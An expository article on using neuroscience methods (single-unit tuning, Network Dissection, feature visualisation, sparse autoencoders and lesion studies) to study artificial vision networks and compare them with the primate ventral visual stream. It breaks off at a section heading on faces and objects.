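# Neuroscience methods for studying artificial neural networks, and unsupervised models of the ventral visual stream

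## Networks, the visual cortex and internal representations

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many small numerical elements, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Engineers set the strength of the connections between these elements by training the network on examples, not by hand. A trained network can be very good at a task such as naming the object in a photograph, but nobody designed its inner workings, and reading the program does not explain how it does the task. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains, and many of their methods also work on artificial networks. Researchers measure what single elements respond to, remove elements to see what fails, decode information from groups of elements, and compare the network's activity with recordings from animals.

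Researchers have taken the comparison between artificial networks and animal brains furthest in vision. Networks that classify photographs predict the firing of neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys surprisingly well, and in 2021 Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues reported that networks trained without human labels do so about as well as networks trained with them. Researchers still disagree about how much they can learn about the brain from such a match, and much of the dispute concerns details of what the networks compute and what the recordings measure.

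### Convolutional networks and how they learn

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit holds one number, its activation, which it computes from the activations of the layer before:

$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

The weight $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$, $b_j$ is a constant offset (the bias), and $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice of $f$ replaces every negative number with zero. Without $f$, a stack of layers of any depth would reduce to a single weighted sum. As a rough biological analogy, *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) compares the sum inside the brackets to the voltage changes that incoming signals cause in a neuron, and the activation after $f$ to the neuron's firing rate.

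In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input only from a small patch of the layer below, and units at different positions share the same weights. Each shared set of weights is called a filter, and the grid of activations it produces as it slides across the image is called a channel. A unit is one channel at one position. For example, a first layer might have 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels of a colour image 224 pixels on a side. Each filter has 27 weights and a bias, so the layer has 1,792 parameters (weights and biases) but about 3.2 million units. If the next layer also has 3 by 3 filters, each of its units depends on 5 by 5 pixels of the image, and the patch keeps growing with depth. AlexNet, the network that demonstrated the potential of this design in 2012, has 8 layers and 60 million parameters.

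Training starts from random weights. The engineer chooses a loss $L$, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, and a procedure called gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The hard part is finding the derivative for weights deep inside the network, where no desired value exists. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the procedure that made this practical. Backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, to find how much each weight contributed to it. The layers between input and output are "hidden" layers, and training alone determines what their units come to respond to.

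In supervised training, people provide the desired output. Hinton's example is a network that reads handwritten digits. Its 256 input units register the presence or absence of ink, its 10 output units stand for the digits, and someone has labeled each training image with the correct digit. Most networks in the vision literature learned this way from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that human annotators sorted into categories.

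Unsupervised training, which here includes what most researchers now call self-supervised training, needs no labels because the training signal comes from the images themselves. In an early example, Zipser (1989), in *The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation*, trained a network to copy a spot of light from a 10 by 10 input array to an identical output array through a hidden layer of one to nine units. With two hidden units, the network learned to encode the spot's position along two perpendicular axes, although it had no position labels. The small hidden layer forced an efficient code, and position was most of what varied between images. Newer networks mostly use other objectives, such as contrastive ones, which pull together the activations for two views of one image and push apart those for different images.

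### The ventral visual stream

Signals from the eye travel through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, V1, at the back of the brain. Beyond V1 and its neighbour V2, visual processing divides into two partly separate streams. The dorsal stream runs up into the parietal lobe, and its neurons specialise in motion and spatial relations. The ventral stream runs through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), and its neurons specialise in shape, colour and objects. Lesions support this division. Damage to ventral areas selectively impairs object identification, while damage to dorsal areas causes more spatial deficits (Trepka, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *STSBench*).

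A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual field in which a stimulus changes its firing. Vision scientists measure its size in degrees of visual angle; a little finger at arm's length covers about one degree. The table gives typical values from *Multi-Scale Spatial Concatenations of Local Features in Natural Scenes and Scene Classification*. The V1 value is for the centre of gaze.

| Area | Receptive field (degrees) | Features that drive the neurons |
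|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.1–1 | Orientation, contrast, fineness of pattern |
| V2 | 1.4 | Single and multiple orientations, crosses, angles |
| V4 | 4.8 | Curvature, orientation, position relative to an object |
| IT | 5.8–12 | Complex shapes and configurations, faces, places |

Responses also become more tolerant of changes in the image along the ventral stream. A V1 neuron that prefers a vertical edge stops responding when the edge moves a degree or two to the side. Many IT neurons keep their preference for an object when its position, size or background changes, and this tolerance is most of what object recognition requires. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) argue that the brain recognises objects rapidly through a largely feedforward cascade, in which signals pass mainly from earlier areas to later ones and end in IT, but that the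 underlying algorithm remains poorly understood.

Convolutional networks clearly resemble the ventral stream, partly because it inspired their design. Their receptive fields grow with depth because filters are stacked, so even an untrained network has this property. The features that units prefer, however, are learned during training. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews evidence that early units in trained networks prefer edges, middle units prefer textures and the final units prefer whole object categories.

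Some evidence also counts against a simple hierarchical picture of the visual cortex. *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* describes networks fitted directly to human brain scans. Their receptive fields widened from V1 to V4 as expected, but the representations they learned did not form a hierarchy. Wider receptive fields in a later area therefore do not prove that it builds its features from those of the earlier area.

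### What electrodes and scanners measure

Neurons signal with spikes, voltage pulses about a millisecond long. An electrode in the cortex picks up spikes from the cells around its tip, and software sorts them by shape to assign them to individual neurons. Successful sorting produces a single-unit recording. If sorting fails or isn't attempted, the result is multi-unit activity, the pooled firing of several neighbouring cells. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* uses one dataset of each kind. The multi-unit dataset doesn't separate individual neurons, but it comes from arrays that stay in place for a long time and covers at least ten times as many images per recording site.

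Researchers must make several choices to reduce a neuron's spikes to one number per stimulus. Trepka and colleagues recorded 2,244 neurons in the dorsal stream while macaques watched 200-millisecond video clips. They counted each neuron's spikes from 40 to 240 milliseconds after the clip began and rescaled the rates. They then averaged the responses to test clips over repeated showings, because a neuron rarely fires in exactly the same way twice, and kept only neurons that fired often enough and responded consistently to the same clip.

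In *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*, Papale, Wang and colleagues recorded from areas V1, V4 and IT of the ventral stream while macaques viewed more than 25,000 natural images. According to *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data*, which reuses the data, the monkeys saw most of these images once, for 200 milliseconds, and a reserved set of 100 images 30 times each. The images seen once are good for fitting a model and the repeated ones for testing it, since averaging over 30 showings removes much of the noise.

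Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery, so most data on human vision come from it. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygenation, which follow neural activity by seconds. It records one value per voxel, a small cube of tissue that typically contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. An fMRI study can show that a patch of cortex responds most strongly to faces, but not what any one neuron in the patch responds to. Two patches with the same average response could contain quite different mixtures of cells.

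### The stimulus-by-unit table

Both kinds of system, the network and the brain, yield data in the same form. Show a set of images, write down the response of every unit or neuron to each, and arrange the numbers in a table with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. This table is the representation of those images in that layer or brain area. Here is a small one, with invented activations:

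| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| House | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Car | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Each column gives the tuning of one unit. Unit 1, for example, responds to the face and hardly to anything else. Each row gives the pattern that one image produces across the layer. If we treat the rows as points in a plane, the house and the car are close together (0.14 apart), and the face is far from both (0.92 from the house). So this layer separates the face from the other two images but barely separates the house from the car.

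Two tables can be compared even if their columns differ, as long as both systems were shown the same images, so that the rows correspond. A network layer may have 100,000 units and a recording 200 neurons, with no unit matching any particular neuron. One way to compare them is with an encoding model, which predicts each neuron's column from the network's columns. The tables don't show how the systems produced the entries. They contain no weights or wiring, and for neurons they usually reduce a fifth of a second of spiking to a single rate.

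### Why methods made for brains suit networks

A trained network is close to an ideal experimental subject. Barrett and colleagues note that a researcher can record every unit's response to any stimulus, see all the connections, make precise lesions, and know both every stimulus the network has encountered and the learning rule that produced its weights. A network also returns the same activations every time an experiment is repeated, unless someone adds randomness, whereas *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a neuron's spikes can differ between identical trials. Many of the statistical methods in neuroscience exist to handle noise and scarce data, so network researchers can often skip them. The main practical exception is a commercial model that outsiders can use only through an online interface, which hides the activations.

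Even with full access to a network, researchers still need methods from neuroscience, because the weights in deeper layers are hard to interpret. In the first layer, the 27 weights of a 3 by 3 colour filter form a tiny picture, which often shows an edge or a patch of colour. Five layers up, a unit may have a few thousand weights, each attached to a unit whose own role is unknown, with a nonlinear function at every step in between. The weights determine exactly how the unit responds to any given image, but a person cannot read from them which images will drive it or what the rest of the network uses it for. Researchers have to find out by showing it images, as physiologists have done with neurons since long before anyone could map their connections. Barrett and colleagues conclude that if full access to a simple system has not produced understanding, better recording tools alone will not produce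 it for the brain.

Neuroscience methods have limits when applied to artificial networks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites work suggesting that these networks' representations are denser and more entangled than the brain's, which could make single units harder to interpret than single neurons.

### An early precedent: Zipser and Andersen (1988)

Researchers were training networks and then examining them like pieces of cortex before modern deep learning. David Zipser and Richard Andersen published the best-known early case in *Nature* in 1988, and a companion paper by Andersen and Zipser (1988), *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, describes the physiology and the model in detail.

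Their problem came from the dorsal stream. The image of a cup moves across the retina whenever the eyes move, yet a person can reach for the cup regardless. The brain must therefore combine the position of the image on the retina with the position of the eyes to obtain a location relative to the head. Andersen and his colleagues had looked for this computation in area 7a of the parietal cortex. They held a monkey's head still, had it look at nine different points in turn, and each time flashed a stimulus at the same place on the retina. Many neurons fired more strongly for some directions of gaze than for others. The receptive field stayed fixed to the retina while eye position scaled the response:

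$$A = G(e_x, e_y) \times W(r_x, r_y)$$

where $A$ is the firing rate, $W$ the response to a stimulus at retinal position $(r_x, r_y)$, and $G$ a gain that depends on eye position $(e_x, e_y)$. For many neurons $G$ was roughly planar, meaning that it rose steadily in one direction of gaze. The group never found a neuron that signalled location relative to the head whatever the direction of gaze. If area 7a held that information, it held it only across many neurons at once.

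The network had three layers. The input layer was a 10 by 10 array of retinal units plus four units for eye position, the hidden layer was small (nine units in one simulation), and the output units were trained to give the location relative to the head. Backpropagation brought the error below the 8-degree spacing of the retinal units within about 1,000 trials. The researchers then tested the hidden units as they had tested the neurons. The hidden units had large receptive fields fixed to the retina, and eye position scaled their responses, mostly in a planar way. The training signal specified only the correct output, not these properties of the hidden units.

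In Zipser's 1989 report, every hidden unit had a planar gain field when all of a cell's activity was counted, compared with about 80% of the neurons. When only the activity evoked by the stimulus was counted, 55% of neurons had planar or steadily rising fields, compared with 78% of hidden units with one output format and 36% with another. Andersen and Zipser had a biological reason for using the format that gave 78%, in which an output unit's activity rises or falls steadily with location. If the animal moved its eyes to look at the stimulus, its eye-position cells could supply the teaching signal. The model never produced the peaked gain fields that Andersen and Zipser found in 22% of cells. They also described their comparison of receptive fields as qualitative, and noted that the most complicated fields in the recordings resembled those of the network before training. Zipser later estimated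 that the hidden units could account for about half of the neurons in the area.

Zipser explicitly declined to conclude that the parietal cortex learns by backpropagation, and a follow-up showed why he was right. In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan trained a network on the same problem by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with reward. Its behaviour resembled that of both the backpropagation network and the neurons. Because two learning rules led to much the same units, the resemblance does not show which of them, if either, the brain uses. It is better evidence for a weaker claim, that the task itself favours this kind of code.

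### Two aims

Researchers apply these methods to networks for two reasons. Some want to understand the network itself, including which units matter, what information its layers carry, and why it mistakes a particular dog for a wolf. Their account of the network can be complete and correct even if no animal works that way. Others want to explain the brain and use the network as a hypothesis about it. They need the network to resemble the brain in the respects their explanation relies on, so known differences are a concern. Barrett and colleagues mention that standard networks produce no spikes and learn by a biologically implausible procedure.

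The two aims are easy to confuse because the same measurement can serve both. The gain fields in Zipser and Andersen's network help explain how it solves its task, and they would do so even if area 7a had contained nothing similar. Showing that the cortex solves the task in the same way requires evidence from the cortex. Conversely, a network can predict neurons' responses accurately even if its users do not understand how it works. They have then replaced one system they do not understand with another that is easier to experiment on.

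## Tuning: what single units respond to

Physiologists often begin work on an unfamiliar piece of cortex by isolating one neuron and finding which stimuli change its firing. They map where in the visual field it responds, vary one property of the stimulus at a time, and look for the image that drives it hardest. All three steps work almost unchanged on network units, and the last is much easier with units than with neurons.

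### From the electrode to the network unit

To map a neuron's receptive field, a physiologist flashes a small stimulus at many positions and marks where firing differs from baseline. For a network unit, the baseline is the response to a blank image. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, moved a set of shapes across the image in two-pixel steps and defined the receptive field as the longest unbroken run of positions at which any shape changed the unit's response. The network's wiring limits the width of the field to 11 pixels in AlexNet's first layer and 163 in its fifth, for an image 227 pixels wide.

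A tuning curve shows how the response changes along one stimulus property. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* describes the usual order of work for units in a network model of mouse V1. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) used gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark stripes, and varied their orientation $\theta$, the fineness of the stripes $f$ (spatial frequency) and their position $\phi$ (phase). The orientation curve averages the activation $a$ over the other two properties:

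$$T(\theta) = \frac{1}{N_\phi N_f}\sum_{\phi,\,f} a(\theta,\phi,f)$$

where $N_\phi$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of phases and frequencies. The peak of $T$ is the unit's preferred orientation. The frequency curve comes next, measured at that orientation, and then the curves for phase and contrast at the preferred orientation and frequency.

Each curve therefore depends on the values at which the experimenter fixed the other properties. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, treat all classic tuning curves as slices through one higher-dimensional landscape. They mapped responses around the images that drove each neuron most strongly and found smooth, bell-shaped tuning from V1 to IT. A slice far from the peak could look flat even if the neuron is sharply tuned to the property being varied.

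In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and Carter (2020) measured tuning curves for ten channels in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. They used computer-drawn arcs that varied in orientation and radius. Each channel had a bell-shaped peak at its own preferred orientation, and colour and brightness made little difference. But barely visible changes to an arc could shift the activation by several standard deviations, which a tuning curve sampled at coarse steps would not show.

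For categories such as faces, which have no natural order, researchers often reduce tuning to a selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\bar a_{\text{pref}} - \bar a_{\text{rest}}}{\bar a_{\text{pref}} + \bar a_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\bar a_{\text{pref}}$ is the mean activation for the preferred class and $\bar a_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean for all other images. With means of 0.8 and 0.2, the index is $(0.8-0.2)/(0.8+0.2) = 0.6$. The index is 0 for a unit with no preference and 1 for a unit that responds only to its preferred class.

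The index ignores the size of the response, so means of 0.08 and 0.02 also give 0.6. It is hard to interpret when activations can be negative, because it can then exceed 1. For example, means of 0.8 and −0.2 give 1.67. It is also biased upwards if the same images are used to choose the preferred class and to compute the index, because the highest class mean is partly due to chance in which images were sampled. Choosing the class with one half of the images and computing the index with the other half avoids this bias.

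### V4 experiments on AlexNet

Pospisil and colleagues tested whether AlexNet contains units tuned like neurons in V4. Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Physiologists had established this with 362 stimuli, made by rotating 51 simple closed shapes to up to eight orientations each. Pospisil and colleagues showed AlexNet the same stimuli in white on black. Most of AlexNet's 1.5 million units are copies of one another at different positions, so the team needed to test only 22,096.

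They then fitted each unit with a model that physiologists had built for V4. It describes every shape $i$ as a list of boundary elements $j$, each with a curvature $c_{ij}$, from −1 for a sharp concavity to +1 for a sharp point, and an angular position $\theta_{ij}$ around the centre:

$$R_i = k\,\max_j\left[\exp\left(-\frac{(c_{ij}-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(\theta_{ij}-\mu_\theta)^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2}\right)\right]$$

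The unit has a preferred curvature $\mu_c$ and a preferred position $\mu_\theta$, with tolerances $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_\theta$. Its response depends only on the best-matching element. The quality of fit is the correlation $r$ between the predicted and actual responses.

V4 neurons largely keep their shape preferences when the shape moves within the receptive field, so a good fit at one position is not enough. Pospisil and colleagues therefore also computed a translation-invariance score, which is 1 if the pattern of responses across shapes is the same at every position and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. For example, one unit in the second layer fitted the curvature model very well, but when the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, its preferences were almost unrelated to the original ones, even though it still responded at 87% of its maximum.

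The paper reports distributions rather than a single percentage of "V4-like" units, and it sets no cut-off for that label. From the second layer on, the median fit was somewhat better than for 109 recorded V4 neurons, but correcting for noise in the recordings raised the V4 median above that of every layer. Translation invariance matched or exceeded the typical V4 value only in the four deepest layers. In a random sample of 100 units from the seventh layer, many scored higher than the average V4 neuron on both measures, and a few came close to the best values ever recorded. These comparisons exclude units whose responses were too sparse, including the 13% that responded to none of the shapes.

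Two controls support the result. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses across the shapes, 99% of fits fell below $r = 0.07$, so the model cannot fit arbitrary data. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units had $r$ above 0.5, and translation invariance dropped sharply in the deep layers.

In photographs, second-layer units with good curvature fits responded just as well to lines and textures as to the edges of objects. In the middle layers, many of the best-fitting units did respond to object boundaries, including one that responded to wolf ears and church steeples, both of which point upwards. In the sixth and seventh layers, the best photograph drove units with good curvature fits four to five times as strongly as the best shape, so curvature can be only part of what they respond to.

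The reviewing editor at *eLife*, which published the paper, objected that the result was unsurprising because brains and networks both adapt to natural images, object borders matter in such images, and convolutional networks tolerate shifts by design. Pospisil and colleagues answered the last point by noting that the untrained network has the same design but little of the tolerance. The editor's broader objection, that we learn little from the match about how cortical cells produce their tuning, is harder to dismiss.

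Later work studies whole layers of many networks instead of single units in one. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) compared 23 networks trained on different visual tasks and found that the ones trained on classification best predicted the responses of V4 neurons. This suggests that tuning to shape properties such as curvature could be a by-product of learning to recognise objects.

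### Labelling every unit: Network Dissection

Testing for curvature requires a good guess about what to test for. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the guess with a large catalogue. They combined several image collections in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. The method treats each channel as one unit and asks how well its activation picks out the pixels of each concept:

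1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the channel's activation map to the size of the image and keep the regions above the threshold as a mask $M$.
3. For each concept with marked region $L$, compute the overlap, summed over the images, as $|M \cap L| / |M \cup L|$.
4. Count the channel as a detector if its best overlap exceeds 0.04.

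The threshold is lenient. If the mask and the concept each cover 10,000 pixels and share 1,000, the overlap is 1,000/19,000, or 0.053, and the channel counts as a detector even though nine tenths of its active area lies outside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that stricter or looser thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also had people check the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise places. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because the catalogue had few suitable words for what those channels respond to.

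Colour and texture detectors dominated the early layers, and more detectors for objects and their parts appeared in the fifth layer. Networks trained without labels, on tasks such as colouring grey photographs or solving jigsaw puzzles, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. These networks predate modern contrastive training.

Bau and colleagues also used the method to test whether single units match concepts better than random directions do. A layer of 256 channels is a space with 256 axes, one for each channel. Rotating these axes at random doesn't change the network's output if the next layer undoes the rotation. But it reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, so training had aligned many concepts with individual channels. The test didn't show whether carefully chosen directions would do better than channels.

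The catalogue was the main bottleneck, and newer methods don't need it. CLIP-Dissect, for example, needs only a list of words and a set of unlabelled images. It matches the words to the images using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) labelled the last layer of a ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, in a similar way and found 146 dog units but only 31 bird units. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, which have largely replaced convolutional networks, and discarded weak matches because not every unit has a clear label. Methods that must label every unit will produce some false labels, as *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) found. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) therefore also checks whether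 a unit responds as its label predicts. On a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, this method ranked first or second in most comparisons with Network Dissection and five later methods.

### Feature visualisation

Labelling methods can only find what is in their images and word lists. With full access to a network, researchers can instead compute the stimulus that a unit responds to most. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and changes the pixels $x$ step by step in the direction that raises the activation $a_j$ of unit $j$:

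$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_j(x)}{\partial x}$$

Gradient ascent can find an image that strongly activates a unit. It uses derivatives, as training does, but changes the image while the weights stay fixed. Without constraints, it tends to produce fine-grained patterns that people can't interpret, so researchers usually add penalties that favour smoother images. They can't compute this derivative for a living neuron, but they can compute it for a network fitted to the neuron. Physiologists have shown the resulting images to animals.

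Feature visualisation can correct a false impression from natural images. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one InceptionV1 channel showed clocks. The method produced curves instead, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a term that rewarded variety. If the channel had a second, equally strong preference, adding this term would probably have revealed it.

An image that activates a unit very strongly may still misrepresent what the unit does most of the time. The same channel was active in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly. Cammarata hand-labelled more than 800 images from all levels of activation, without seeing the activations. The strongest responses were to curves, but many weaker ones were to images in which he had marked no curve. When the researchers weighted each image by its activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attribute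 the rest to labelling errors and misfires.

### Mixed selectivity and superposition

Many units have no single description of this kind. A unit may respond strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, but to little in between. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and researchers who study the inner workings of networks call it polysemanticity. It is the main difficulty with the methods described so far, because each returns one answer per unit. Network Dissection keeps only the best-matching concept. Suppose that a unit's mean activation is 0.8 for two of ten equally common classes and 0.1 for the other eight. The mean over the nine classes other than the "preferred" one is 0.18, so the selectivity index is 0.64. This is higher than in the earlier example, and it doesn't show that the unit has two preferred classes.

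Some units seem mixed only until they are described better. The unit that responds to wolf ears and steeples, for example, seems quite coherent when described by shape instead of by object. For other units, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes an extension of Network Dissection that searches for logical combinations such as "cat OR dog". This gives a more accurate label but doesn't explain why the unit responds to both.

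A possible reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a car, that the network represents. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, define it as $y = Az$, where $z$ lists the strengths of $n$ features, $y$ lists the activations of $m$ units, and $m < n$. With three features (face, house and car) and two units, $A$ might be

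$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.7 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

A face activates only unit 1, a house only unit 2, and a car both. Unit 1 is polysemantic because it responds to both faces and cars. Together, the two units can still distinguish the three objects if only one appears at a time. But a face next to a house gives the pattern (1, 1), the same as a strong car signal. So superposition works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. For random $A$, the number of units needed grows roughly as $k \ln(n/k)$, where $n$ is the total number of features and $k$ is the number active together. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, this is about 69, times a constant factor.

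Liu and colleagues treat superposition as an assumption that needs testing, and they mention evidence against it. Some kinds of tuning, such as that of face cells, recur across individuals and species, which suggests that certain important features have dedicated neurons. Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment is consistent with this, since many concepts aligned with single channels. If superposition is common, it lowers the scores that researchers use to compare networks, even when the networks represent the same features.

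### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions across units, researchers should look for directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns them from the activations $h$ of one layer:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $h$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths, usually much longer than $h$, and $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. A common version keeps only the $k$ largest. The decoder rebuilds the layer's activations from the nonzero strengths, and training minimises the error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction across units, which researchers interpret with tuning curves and top images, as they would a single unit.

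The preferred orientations of InceptionV1's curve channels cover the full circle except for some unexpected gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network and measured the resulting features with the same artificial arcs. Some of the features responded to curves at orientations in the gaps, which showed that the network represents those curves even though it has no individual units for them.

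It is less clear whether these features are the network's own or partly an accident of how the autoencoder was trained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of the 2019 language model GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as found again if another autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

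Removing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or the language model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. The unstable features responded mostly to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. As a group, however, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. The autoencoders seem to have learned different axes for the same region, just as any two non-parallel directions in a plane can serve as its axes.

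Stability also depends on how many features the researcher lets the autoencoder keep active at a time. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across starting points when that number was 64, 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256. Both studies used text, so the figures may not carry over to vision. A plausible label also does not show that a feature reflects something the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights still produced features that seemed to make sense.

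## Lesions: what happens when units are removed

A unit's tuning shows what it responds to, but not whether the network uses the response. A unit that responds to beds may not help the network recognize bedrooms. Lesion studies test this by silencing the unit and measuring what the network can no longer do.

### Dissociations

Neurologists reason in the same way about patients with brain damage. *Neural computations in prosopagnosia* describes PS, a patient with lesions in her ventral stream and pure acquired prosopagnosia, a loss of face recognition that leaves other recognition largely intact. The damaged tissue could have been specialised for faces. Alternatively, faces may be harder to recognise than chairs or cups, because they all have the same parts in the same arrangement. In that case, damage to a general-purpose system could impair face recognition first.

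In a double dissociation, lesion A impairs performance on faces more than on objects, and lesion B does the reverse. This is stronger evidence than a single dissociation because a difference in task difficulty alone can't explain both results. Even so, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cites work showing that single-lesion experiments can give a biased picture of causes, even when researchers combine them into double dissociations. A natural injury rarely follows the boundaries of a functional system, so it may damage several systems at once or cut the connections between them.

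### Silencing units in a network

In a network, researchers choose exactly which units to remove. They fix the activations of a set of units $S$ so that these no longer depend on the input, and then measure accuracy on each task. Removing any large group of units may do some harm, so they repeat the test with random sets of the same size. The effect specific to $S$ on task $T$ is

$$E_T(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_T^{-R_k} - A_T^{-S}$$

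where $A_T^{-S}$ is the accuracy after removing $S$, and $A_T^{-R_k}$ is the accuracy after removing the $k$-th of $K$ random sets. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 60% without $S$, but to 85% on average without a random set, then 25 of the 30 lost points depend on which units were in $S$. A double dissociation needs one set with a large effect on faces and a small one on objects, and another set with the reverse.

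Researchers must also decide what value to fix the activations at. The usual choices are zero and the unit's mean over many images, and the results can differ. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 1. Setting it to zero changes nothing for nine images in ten, while setting it to 1 changes the input to the next layer for every image. If the unit instead always stays between 9 and 11, it carries little information about the image, but the next layer was trained with an input of about 10 from it, so setting the unit to zero could do serious damage, while setting it to 10 would do almost none.

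Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing units in convolutional networks at their mean activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. We would expect this if many of the units were usually silent. The researchers used zeros in the rest of their experiments.

### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether class-selective units matter more to a network than other units. They studied a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they treated a whole channel as one unit. For each unit, they computed the selectivity index, silenced the unit, and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

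A unit's selectivity did not predict well how much damage its removal would do. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when silenced. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Depth may explain part of this, because selectivity was higher in later layers and lesions there did less damage. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they found that most of the negative correlation came from the early layers and that the later ones showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective channels mattered no more than the others. They concluded that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that using such units to explain a network could be misleading.

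Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides damage to particular classes. They silenced single channels in AlexNet and an 18-layer network, each trained on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a channel in AlexNet's fifth layer that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Each class had only 200 of the 73,000 test images, so these two drops together lower overall accuracy by about 0.1 points.

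Effects like the bed channel's were common in that layer. For more than half of the channels, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, and removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing a more selective channel tended to do more damage to the class it affected most.

Picking the worst of 365 classes will produce some large drops by chance, but two results suggest that chance isn't the main explanation. Zhou and colleagues silenced random directions in the layer, using the same kind of rotation as Bau and colleagues, and this damaged the worst class less than silencing single channels did. They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a channel's selectivity for each class, which class would suffer most. It was right for 38% of channels in networks it had not seen. A third comparison is less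 informative because the search had chosen the channels for the damage they did. Removing the ten channels that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random channels did almost nothing.

The findings of the two papers are compatible. Removing a selective unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity doesn't predict large drops in overall accuracy, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as important. To learn why a network fails on bedrooms, the right measure is its accuracy on bedrooms. Neither study shows that a network needs selective units to perform well. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that lesions in a trained network can't settle this, because the network might have learned an equally good solution without selective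 units. To find out, researchers would have to discourage selectivity during training and see whether accuracy falls.

### Separate systems for faces and objects

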